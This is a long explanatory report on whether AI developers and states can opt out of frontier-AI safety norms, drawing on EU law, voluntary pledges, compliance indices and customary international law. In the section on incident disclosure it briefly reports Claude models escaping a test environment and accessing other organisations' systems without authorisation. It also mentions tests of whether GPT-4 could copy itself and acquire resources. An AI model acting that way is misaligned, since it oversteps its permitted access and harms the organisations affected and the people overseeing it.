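# Whether AI developers and states can opt out of emerging safety norms

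## What a safety norm is, and what opting out of one could mean

In July 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and develops large AI models, declined to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code turns duties in the AI Act, an EU statute, into practical steps. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code, so it is not obvious what the refusal achieved.

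Staying outside the Code did rather little to free Meta from the Act. A developer that does so has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces these rules. Meta gave up a ready-made way to prove compliance but avoided committing itself to whatever the Code contains beyond the Act.

The same question comes up outside Europe. Developers and governments have so far managed the risks of the most advanced AI largely through practices that no treaty requires. A developer might publish a safety framework, which sets out which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear, or let outsiders test a model before release. Other developers do the same, governments begin to expect it, and eventually a company or state that refuses looks like a holdout. International lawyers have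 long considered whether a state that keeps refusing is exempt, and they have a fairly developed answer, but most of it does not apply to companies.

### Norms, soft law, treaties and custom

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so models drop out of the category as better ones appear. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that only a handful of companies develop it, because of the computing power, energy, capital and specialised skill the work requires. A safety norm therefore loses much more coverage when one of six or seven firms refuses to follow it than it would if one of six hundred did.

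A norm is a standard of behaviour that the members of a group expect from one another. A common practice is not necessarily a norm. Frontier developers all train their models in large data centres, for example, but nobody would reproach a developer that found another way. But if a developer released a very capable model without any safety testing, customers, officials and probably its own staff would want to know why, and that demand for a reason is a fair sign that a norm exists. A de facto safety norm is a safety practice that most of the relevant actors follow, or that others expect of them, though no treaty requires it. This definition includes practices that are expected but not yet widely followed.

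Soft law consists of norms that actors write down without making them legally binding in themselves, such as commitments, codes and declarations. The Code of Practice is slightly unusual soft law because it is tied to a statute, the AI Act. The Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool and has accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A company can leave the Code unsigned without breaking the law, provided that what it does instead meets the Act's requirements.

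A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that consent to it, usually by ratifying it. Companies do not become parties to treaties. No global treaty prescribes safety practices for frontier AI. By late November 2026, the EU had renewed its push for a global AI pact but had not yet won over President Trump, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

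That leaves customary international law, or custom for short. Custom is unwritten law for states, and it forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Nobody signs anything, so a state can find itself under a rule that it never formally agreed to. The usual guide to the subject comes from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, which in 2018 adopted sixteen conclusions on how to recognise a rule of custom. One of the sixteen, as the summary in the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* records, concerns the state that objects persistently. (The conclusions are soft law themselves. The UN General Assembly took note of them, and no state ratified them.)

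A single practice can have several of these forms at once. For example, a developer may do adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, because its peers do. It may also have promised to do it in its own safety framework. And if the model is advanced enough to fall into the AI Act's category of models "with systemic risk", the Act requires it. Whether adversarial testing is obligatory therefore depends on which form is meant, and an actor that wants to opt out of the practice has to opt out of each form separately.

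### What can hold an actor to a practice

Four things can do so: the expectations of others, the actor's own promise, domestic law and international law.

Social expectations put pressure on a company because customers hesitate, employees complain and officials scrutinize it more closely if it defies them. Voluntary codes can make such expectations more definite. Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules* discusses a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, and predicts that it may become a benchmark for regulators and customers despite being voluntary, much as the B Corp certificate has for social and environmental responsibility. No office grants exemptions from a social expectation, but an actor can accept the consequences of defying it or persuade enough others that it is a bad one.

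An actor's own promise is different because the actor chose to make it and can usually withdraw it. Such promises include a developer's safety framework, a company's signature under a code, and a government's declaration at a summit, if the government meant it as a political statement and not as a treaty. The Commission tells signatories of the Code of Practice that they may withdraw at any time. A promise may still matter in court, even after it is withdrawn. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that tort law, under which people claim damages for harm, treats voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable practice, particularly where a company has publicly committed to them. This is a general point about tort law, and a court would still have to decide what a given safety pledge is evidence of.

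Domestic law binds companies whether or not they consent. The term here includes EU law, since a statute like the AI Act applies to companies directly. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A statute can exempt some companies, but the legislature decides which ones. For example, the AI Act relieves providers of genuinely open-source models of some documentation duties. That relief does not cover models that pose systemic risk, as Constantin explained in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), so Meta could not escape the heavier duties by publishing the weights of such a model (the learned numbers that make it work).

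International law, meaning treaties and custom, binds states in their dealings with each other. A state that breaks a rule owes it to the injured states to end the breach and make reparation for any damage. Enforcement is patchy because an international court generally cannot hear a case against a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. States may therefore get away with a breach even though the rule still binds them.

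### The acts that people call opting out

People use "opting out" for at least four acts, which have little in common beyond the wish to stay free.

An actor can decline to sign, as Meta did, or sign only in part. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, and has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Declining to sign avoids only the obligations that signing would have created.

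An actor can also withdraw an earlier promise. A company can usually do this by publishing a new policy. A state that has joined a treaty can leave only on the terms that the treaty or the general law of treaties allows. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. Some people are already thinking about exit from AI agreements that do not exist yet, as the subtitle of *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI: Objectives and Exit* (2026) shows.

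A developer or state can also object while a rule is still forming, before it owes anything, to make sure that the rule never binds it. Under customary international law, a state that objects in time and keeps objecting (a "persistent objector") can remain exempt from the rule that comes to bind the others.

Finally, an actor can choose not to comply. This starts to resemble an objection only if the actor does it openly and defends its conduct, because nobody else learns of a disagreement if it does it quietly. A developer that skips a test has not taken a position on whether it had to run one, just as a driver who speeds has not claimed to be exempt from the speed limit.

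The table shows who can free themselves, at least in part, by each act. "Own promise" covers political pledges and company policies, while treaties fall under the last column.

| Act | Social expectation | Own promise | Domestic law | International law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to sign | State and company, if others join in | State and company | No one | State only, for treaties |
| Withdrawing a promise | State and company, if others join in | State and company, for the future | No one | State only, where treaty law allows it |
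| Objecting while a rule is forming | State and company, if others join in | No one | No one | State only, for custom |
| Simply not complying | State and company, if others join in | No one | No one | No one |

A persistent objector claims an exemption from a rule that stays in force for everyone else. Companies and states don't get that exemption by opposing or repealing domestic laws, which is why the column on domestic law may look bleak. Companies often object to bills successfully, but a company that persuades a legislature to drop a rule changes the law for its competitors too. If it fails, the statute applies to it as if it had never objected. A state can repeal its own statutes whenever it has the votes, but this also changes the law rather than exempting the state from a rule that still binds others.

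The column on social expectation is uniform for a different reason. Each of the four acts has little effect on an expectation if one actor does it alone, but can weaken it if enough others do the same. In a field with a handful of developers, two or three others may be enough.

### Why a state and a company need different answers

States make the rules of international law themselves and then live under them. They make these rules by concluding treaties and, in the case of custom, through what they do and the legal reasons they give for it. A state's objection therefore counts in the formation of custom, a little like a vote on a proposed law. But unlike a member of parliament who loses a vote, a persistent objector does not have to obey the resulting rule. That exemption makes some sense among states that regard one another as equals and accept no legislature above them.

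A company is subject to the laws of the places where it does business, often several. Mondaq explains that the AI Act applies to a UK company that places an AI system on the EU market, although the UK has left the Union. Coming from a country that does not support the Act doesn't exempt a company either. Chinese companies were among the developers that received the Commission's first requests for information in late August 2026, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). To avoid a country's law, a company has to keep its products out of that country and lose its sales there, an option the table does not include. In the EU, it may also have to prevent its systems from being used elsewhere in ways that affect people there, since the AI Act also covers uses of AI whose outputs affect people in the EU.

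Custom can still apply to a company, but mostly through a state. Judges sometimes apply it directly, and the commentary in the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) observes that people involved with national courts increasingly have to identify rules of custom. More often, custom takes effect through legislation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI, partly because of the precautionary principle, the idea that a grave hazard can call for action before it is proved. If the argument is right, the obligation falls on governments, and a developer would encounter it as a statute. But the argument is far from settled, and the paper itself quotes a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 found no authoritative decision of an international court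 recognising precaution as a principle of custom.

A hypothetical case shows how the answers for states and developers can differ. Suppose states came to accept a legal duty to make developers open every frontier model to outside testers before release. A government that had objected consistently from the start would not be bound by this rule. A developer based in its territory might benefit at home, because its government would have no international duty to impose the testing. In the EU, the same developer would still have to follow any testing rules in EU law, and its government's objection would be no defence. If another developer had objected just as consistently, but its own government accepted the rule and passed a testing law, the developer's objections would not exempt it from that law.

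Publishing a safety framework and letting outsiders test a model before release are mostly company practices, and a company's conduct does not by itself create customary international law. However many developers adopt a practice, a government has no customary rule to object to until states also adopt it and treat it as a legal obligation.

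## How safety practices spread without a treaty, and how far they are followed

Officials and outside experts now expect a frontier developer to do roughly five things. It should publish a safety framework. Before releasing a model, it should test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It should publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, failures and test results. It should give outside evaluators access to the model, and it should disclose incidents in which its systems got out of control. Each practice began with one or two companies, and others adopted it before any law required it.

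### Where the five practices started

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card that reported tests for dangerous capabilities. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, ran some of these tests to find out whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It found early versions ineffective at this, but it never had the version that OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses). The release therefore included three of the practices (publishing a system card, testing for dangerous capabilities and giving outsiders access), though outside access was already the weakest of them.

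The predecessor of the system card was the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short sheet on each model's intended uses and measured performance. Most of what the GPT-4 system card added concerned the model's dangers.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company set its own thresholds, so a "high" risk at one company was not necessarily a "high" risk at another.

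Public disclosure of incidents came last. The early pledges covered sharing information with governments and other companies, but not with the public. In 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic publicly reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own.

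### From one company's policy to joint pledges

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time that the pledge was non-binding and covered only models better than those already available. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments included having internal and external teams test models, reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and sharing information about risks. They did not include publishing a safety framework, and no company had written one by July 2023.

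*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scope of the pledge changed between the first two rounds. In July it applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have signed without having to do anything. From September it applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model, so mid-ranking companies also had obligations whenever they improved on their best model. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. President Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the commitments.

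In October 2023, the G7 governments adopted a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, through what is known as the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme to go with it. Organisations fill in a standard questionnaire on how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, many of which do not build frontier models. There is no penalty for answering poorly or not answering, but all participants answer the same questions, which was not the case under earlier pledges.

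Safety frameworks spread mainly through the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised there to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, as ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reported. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The number of signatories later reached 20, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

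The deadline for the Seoul pledge was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks that month, and xAI published a draft. Over all of 2025, twelve companies published or updated a framework. The deadline made it easy to see which companies had not kept the pledge, and it probably did more to spread the practice than the pledge's wording did.

By 2025, people outside the companies had begun to treat some safety practices as obligations. A few years earlier, a missing model card would have surprised nobody. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, at first as an experimental version, and published a model card only some weeks later. That August, about sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul pledge.

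Governments have since written parts of the five practices into the EU's Code of Practice and the laws of several American states. The US federal government has kept its arrangements voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework under which developers can choose to give the government access to models before release, and in September he signed his own pledge with the industry.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

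The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump told federal agencies the same day to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) Those who signed with him were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others train their models on. Every company that trains and deploys frontier models should, under the Accord, set up four layers of control:

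1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure it does not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
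4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

This covers only part of the five practices. The first layer includes watching for dangerous capabilities. The third brings in an outsider to check the company's controls, but an auditor might do that without testing the model for dangerous capabilities. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, whether a framework, a system card or an account of an incident, so the company can choose whether to tell the public about problems its board committee hears about.

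The signatories appointed no common auditor and chose no single testing method, though they agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The text had no penalties or timetable. Trump called it morally binding. The signatories said only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

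The idea for the American pledge seems to have come from Zuckerberg. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that he discussed it with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president, then took it to Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Those reports rest on unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. If they are right, Meta supplied most of the pledge's text fourteen months after refusing Europe's Code of Practice, so its refusal in 2025 does not seem to have been an objection to all safety commitments.

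Several people attended the lunch without signing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. Not all of them should be counted as objectors, since Microsoft and Amazon signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul pledge, and Microsoft has agreed to let the US government evaluate its models before release. Whether a company signed is weak evidence of what it does.

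On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set deadlines for the Accord, which previously had none. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies were to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum standards for those controls, and they would "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

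Like the Seoul deadline, the dates matter because meeting them is a matter of fact. Whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 is less open to dispute than whether its controls are "robust". A company that misses the date will have to explain itself if someone asks, but the White House statement did not specify any consequences for failing to give a good explanation.

### Why the next company joins

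*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, is the best-known account of how norms spread among states. It divides the process into three stages. In the first, norm emergence, people who believe in a practice, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others to adopt it. Many norms never get past this stage. If the entrepreneurs win over enough states, the process passes a tipping point and the second stage, the norm cascade, begins. States now join largely because others have, since they care about their reputation and want to be seen as legitimate. In the last stage, internalisation, the practice becomes so ordinary that people stop arguing about it and officials follow it from habit.

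Finnemore and Sikkink put a norm's tipping point at around a third of the world's states, though they did not claim to have a theory of why. In one of their examples, about 60 states supported a landmine ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. They added that some states count for more than others because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them; a landmine ban, for example, needs the support of some of the countries that make landmines.

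Safety frameworks fit the first two stages quite well. Anthropic and a few researchers promoted the idea in 2023, and the rush of early 2025 resembles a cascade. The frameworks have not reached the third stage, where a norm becomes a habit. Developers still rewrite them every few months and dispute what belongs in them.

For *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, the software paired people at random within their group and showed both partners the same photograph of a face. Each typed a name for the face without seeing the other's answer. They earned a little money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. Nobody could see the whole group, yet nearly everyone in a group eventually used the same name.

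The researchers then added confederates, who always typed a different name and never gave in. The groups had between 20 and 30 members, including the confederates, whose share ranged from about 15% to 35%. The new name took over in every group where confederates made up at least a quarter of the members, and in no others. In the groups where it took over, between 72% and 100% of members adopted it. In one case a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success. The 25% threshold matched the prediction of the researchers' model, although in the model the threshold rises if people remember more of their past rounds.

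A third of seven developers is between two and three, and a quarter is just under two. Neither piece of work shows that two or three committed companies can get the rest to follow, though this may be true.

Finnemore and Sikkink studied a world of nearly two hundred states, most of which lose little to their neighbours by granting women the vote or giving up landmines. A developer that delays a release by a month for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. The experiment resembles AI development even less, because its participants only wanted to match and had no reason to care which name won. Once everyone used the same name, nobody could gain by using another, whereas a developer may gain by skipping the tests that all its rivals run. Unlike the participants, real firms also know who their rivals are, talk to them, and can see which of them matters most. The experiment doesn't favour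 safer practices either, since a quarter of the group could overturn a good convention as easily as a bad one. By the same finding, if two of seven developers stopped testing for good, the rest might follow.

### An invented example with seven developers

The effect of cost is easier to see with numbers. The following ones are made up and measure nothing real.

Suppose there are seven developers, so each has six peers. For each developer, the delay and staff needed to comply with a practice amount to a loss of 3 units. The benefit of complying, in the same units, is 10 times the share of its peers that comply, because customers and officials hold a refusal against a company more when refusing is rare. A developer therefore complies once more than 30% of its peers do, because 10 × 0.3 = 3.

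Developer A adopts the practice alone, out of conviction. B then has one complying peer out of six, or 17%. Joining would bring B a benefit of 1.7 at a cost of 3, so it stays out. C reasons the same way, and the practice stays at one company. If B and C agree to join on the same day, each has two complying peers out of six, or 33%, and the benefit of 3.3 exceeds the cost. D then has three complying peers and a benefit of 5, so it joins too, and E and F follow. Events like the White House ceremony of 2023 and the Seoul summit may have worked this way, by letting companies move together when none would have been the second to join on its own.

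G has a different business, and complying would cost it 12. It would gain only 10 even if all six of its peers complied, so adoption by others is not enough to bring it in. G would join only if the cost fell or a legislature penalized it for staying out.

If A leaves when only B and C have joined, each of them has one complying peer left. Their benefit falls back to 1.7, below the cost of 3, so both leave. If A leaves after D, E and F have also joined, each remaining developer still has four complying peers out of six. That gives a benefit of 6.7, which is above the cost, so the practice survives.

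That assumes A's departure leaves the cost of complying unchanged, which is doubtful if A is the market leader. If the leader releases its models sooner by skipping tests, its rivals lose more sales for every week they spend testing. If this raises their cost from 3 to 7, complying is no longer worthwhile for any of the five, and they all stop. A could resume complying the next year and again be the only one, because each of the others is waiting for someone else to be second.

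The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers twice a year, records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing what competitors do.

The example leaves out important factors, above all conviction. A developer whose staff believe in testing may keep testing at a loss, as A did at the start. The example also treats compliance as all or nothing. In practice, a company can keep a practice in name while doing less of what it involves, which is much harder for outsiders to notice than dropping the practice altogether.

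### How far developers keep to what they promised

The first systematic check of compliance covered the 2023 White House commitments. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. They scored the pair 1 if a document showed that the company had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

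The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before evidence collection ended. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

Some of these zeros are probably unfair. A company that guards its weights well may prefer not to explain how, and signatories had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a few of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models. The scores therefore understate what companies did, because they measure only what outsiders could verify. But a norm that works through reputation depends mostly on what outsiders can verify.

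It is also unclear how much signing the pledge changed what companies did. Early signatories tended to score higher, and the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These companies may already have been doing most of what they pledged. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they would have done without the pledge, which is needed to judge its effect.

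Those scores describe the models and practices of 2024. The most detailed recent evidence is the index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine developers, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a survey. Seven outside experts gave grades from A to F, and the index reports their averages. The table gives the overall grades, with scores out of 4.3, and the grades for the three areas closest to the five practices.

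| Developer | Home | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
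| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

These grades are judgements by experts who chose their own weights and marked against an absolute standard, so a C does not mean that a developer kept half its promises. The grades also can't be compared with the percentages for 2023. Four of the nine developers (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the survey, which left the panel with less evidence about them. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as monitoring, because a developer cannot easily monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer. But the developer could still test the model before release and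 publish the results, and arguably has more reason to do so because it cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

Developers' safety practices did not always match what they had signed. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code, rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because its framework had become more detailed. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) both signed the Seoul pledge to publish a framework, but Z.ai still had none in mid-2026, and the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Mistral publish a full one.

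The other two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had no published framework either, but neither had signed at Seoul. All three Chinese companies rely mainly on their government's rules to decide what safety requires, and the small credit that Z.ai and Alibaba received for frameworks largely reflects those rules. One of the experts described this strategy for the gravest risks as "complete passivity". It still differs from rejecting the practice, because a company that waits for its government's instructions would probably publish a framework if told to. The three companies also differ from one another. Z.ai answered the survey, and the panel credited Alibaba with disclosing more openly than its peers how its models misbehave.

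### Which practices are nearly universal and which are patchy

Nearly all the leading American developers have published a safety framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Rule-makers also agree on this practice more than on any other. CSIS compared nine documents: six bills from American states, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul pledge and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require a developer to adopt a framework, publish at least a shortened version, assess its model's risks and reduce them. This agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds because most of the nine come from one country, and lawmakers and developers partly copied each other. The bills that became law were the ones closest to what companies already did.

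A developer can adopt a safety framework without accepting much constraint. Many frameworks lack measurable thresholds, and it is often unclear who in the company has the authority to stop a release. xAI has a framework and tests its models, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment.

System cards are also common, in the loose sense that leading developers now publish some account of their new models. Information sharing was the only one of the table's three areas in which no developer failed. That area also covers incident reports and companies' public positions on regulation, so the grades are only a rough guide to system cards. Tests for dangerous capabilities are less common than the system cards that should report them. Four of the nine developers, all from outside the United States, failed on risk assessment. There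 are gaps in testing even among the other five. xAI, for example, had no results on whether its models could do AI research, which could speed up the development of more capable systems.

Developers are less consistent about giving outside evaluators access. CSIS names five that have agreements for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test their models before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is not among them. Legislators in California and New York included compulsory outside evaluation in their bills but later removed it, in New York after fierce opposition, while Illinois legislators kept it. If the six signatories of the Accord do hire their auditors, outside evaluation will extend to Meta and Nvidia, but as a narrower check of internal controls by an auditor the company chooses and pays.

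Incident disclosure is the hardest of the five practices to judge, because outsiders can see which companies have published no framework but cannot count the incidents a company kept to itself. A developer can therefore stop disclosing incidents without anyone outside noticing. The documents that require disclosure also set different deadlines, from 72 hours in New York to periods elsewhere that depend on how serious the incident is. The disclosures of 2026 came from three developers, all American and all among the better-graded ones, which may mean that they have more incidents, look harder for them, or are more willing to report them.

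## When a common practice becomes customary international law

A state needs an exemption from a rule only if the rule exists. Lawyers decide whether a customary rule exists using the two-part test in the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018). States must generally follow a practice, and they must accept it as law. A state meets the second part, called *opinio juris*, when it follows the practice because it believes the law requires or permits it, not merely because doing so is wise or polite.

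Anyone who claims that a custom exists has to show separately that states follow the practice and that they believe the law requires it. A common practice is not enough by itself, and neither is a shared belief about what the law should be if states have not acted on it. If every government with a frontier developer on its territory arranged outside testing because it seemed prudent, that would not make the practice customary law.

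### Whose conduct counts

The practice must be that of states. The Commission's commentary on its conclusions lists transnational corporations among the actors whose conduct neither creates custom nor serves as direct evidence of it. Their conduct matters only if states endorse or react to it.

A dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua shows how private conduct can matter in this indirect way. People on the Costa Rican bank of the San Juan River had long fished there to feed themselves, although the river belongs to Nicaragua. In 2009 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that they had a customary right to do so. It gave particular weight to Nicaragua's failure to deny such a right in that time.

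Anthropic created no state practice when it published its safety framework, because it is a private company. An American state that passes a law requiring such frameworks does create state practice, because the conduct of a country's regions counts as the country's own, though it usually carries less weight than the central government's conduct. This weakens the evidence on AI, much of which comes from American states.

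The conduct of the European Union can also count as state practice, at least where its members have transferred powers to it, so the AI Act might count as the practice of all its member states. In comments the United Nations compiled in 2018, the United States asked the International Law Commission to drop this idea and treat international organisations like any other non-state actor, but the Commission kept it.

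State practice takes many forms, including laws, court judgments, diplomatic letters and deliberate inaction. It counts only if other states know about it, though it need not be public. Governments that test AI models often keep the results confidential, and a test that no other government knows about cannot contribute to a custom.

### How general the practice must be, and for how long

The International Law Commission did not set a minimum number of states that must follow a practice. The practice must be widespread and representative, and the states that follow it should include those that had an opportunity to do so. Because all states conduct diplomatic relations, a rule about embassies needs support from a great many of them. When only a few states engage in an activity, their practice can be enough to form a rule if the other states accept it as law.

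The practice must also be consistent, but it can survive some breaches. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ explained that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by relying on an exception. Suppose there were a duty to test AI models and a government let a developer skip the tests. The government would support the duty if it called this an emergency exception, but would weaken the duty if it denied that the duty existed.

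A practice does not have to last for a minimum period to become customary international law. Some rules on outer space and the sea formed quickly, although the International Law Commission says that some time must pass and that there is no "instant custom". Belarus thought it premature to give up duration as a criterion entirely. Being new would therefore not by itself stop AI safety practices from becoming custom if states took them up.

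### How the North Sea cases separated habit from law

The leading authority on how long a practice must last, and whether habit is enough to make it law, is the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969). West Germany could not agree with Denmark and the Netherlands on how to divide the seabed. The two neighbours wanted equidistance, under which every point on a boundary is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Germany's coast curves inwards, so the lines on either side would have converged and left it with a small share.

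The equidistance method appeared in the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf, which Germany had signed but never ratified. Because Germany was not a party, Denmark and the Netherlands argued, among other things, that equidistance had become customary international law and bound Germany anyway.

The Court rejected this by eleven votes to six. It first doubted that the treaty provision was of a kind that could serve as a general rule of law, partly because the treaty required states to try to agree before using equidistance, and partly because it allowed reservations to the provision, which let states join the treaty without accepting it.

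The treaty had been in force for less than five years, but the Court did not think this ruled out a new custom. It required that state practice during the period, "short though it might be", had been extensive and virtually uniform, including the practice of states whose interests the rule specially affected. The practice also had to show a general recognition that a legal obligation was involved.

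Denmark and the Netherlands pointed to about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance. More than half of the states concerned had joined the treaty or soon would, so they were presumably applying it. Nothing showed that the other states had felt legally obliged to use the method, and they may have found it convenient. The Court compared this with ceremony and protocol, where states do many things almost invariably, but out of courtesy or tradition rather than from a sense of legal duty.

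Panagis and Tzanakopoulos, in *North Sea Continental Shelf*, remark that the judgment was not particularly illuminating on how to draw boundaries at sea. Its account of custom has lasted better. Its treatment of the fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance poses a difficulty for AI safety norms, because governments have many reasons to want models tested that have nothing to do with international law, such as protecting their own networks, reassuring voters or learning what the models can do. However many governments arrange tests for such reasons, they are in the same position as the states that used equidistance because it was convenient, and their practice does not show that they believe the law requires it.

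### What shows that states accept a practice as law

The clearest evidence that a state accepts a practice as law is its public statement that international law requires the practice. Diplomatic letters, official legal opinions, court judgments and votes on resolutions can also be evidence. National legislation is weaker evidence because it usually results from political choices, but it counts for more if the legislature says it is implementing international law. Silence can count as acceptance only under certain conditions.

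A state's conduct also does little to support a customary rule if the state declares that no rule requires it. The Commission considers acceptance of a practice as law more likely when the practice goes against a state's clear interests or places a heavy burden on it. A government that delayed its leading developer's release for outside tests, while rival countries did not delay theirs, would therefore provide better evidence of acceptance than one whose developers had already agreed to the tests.

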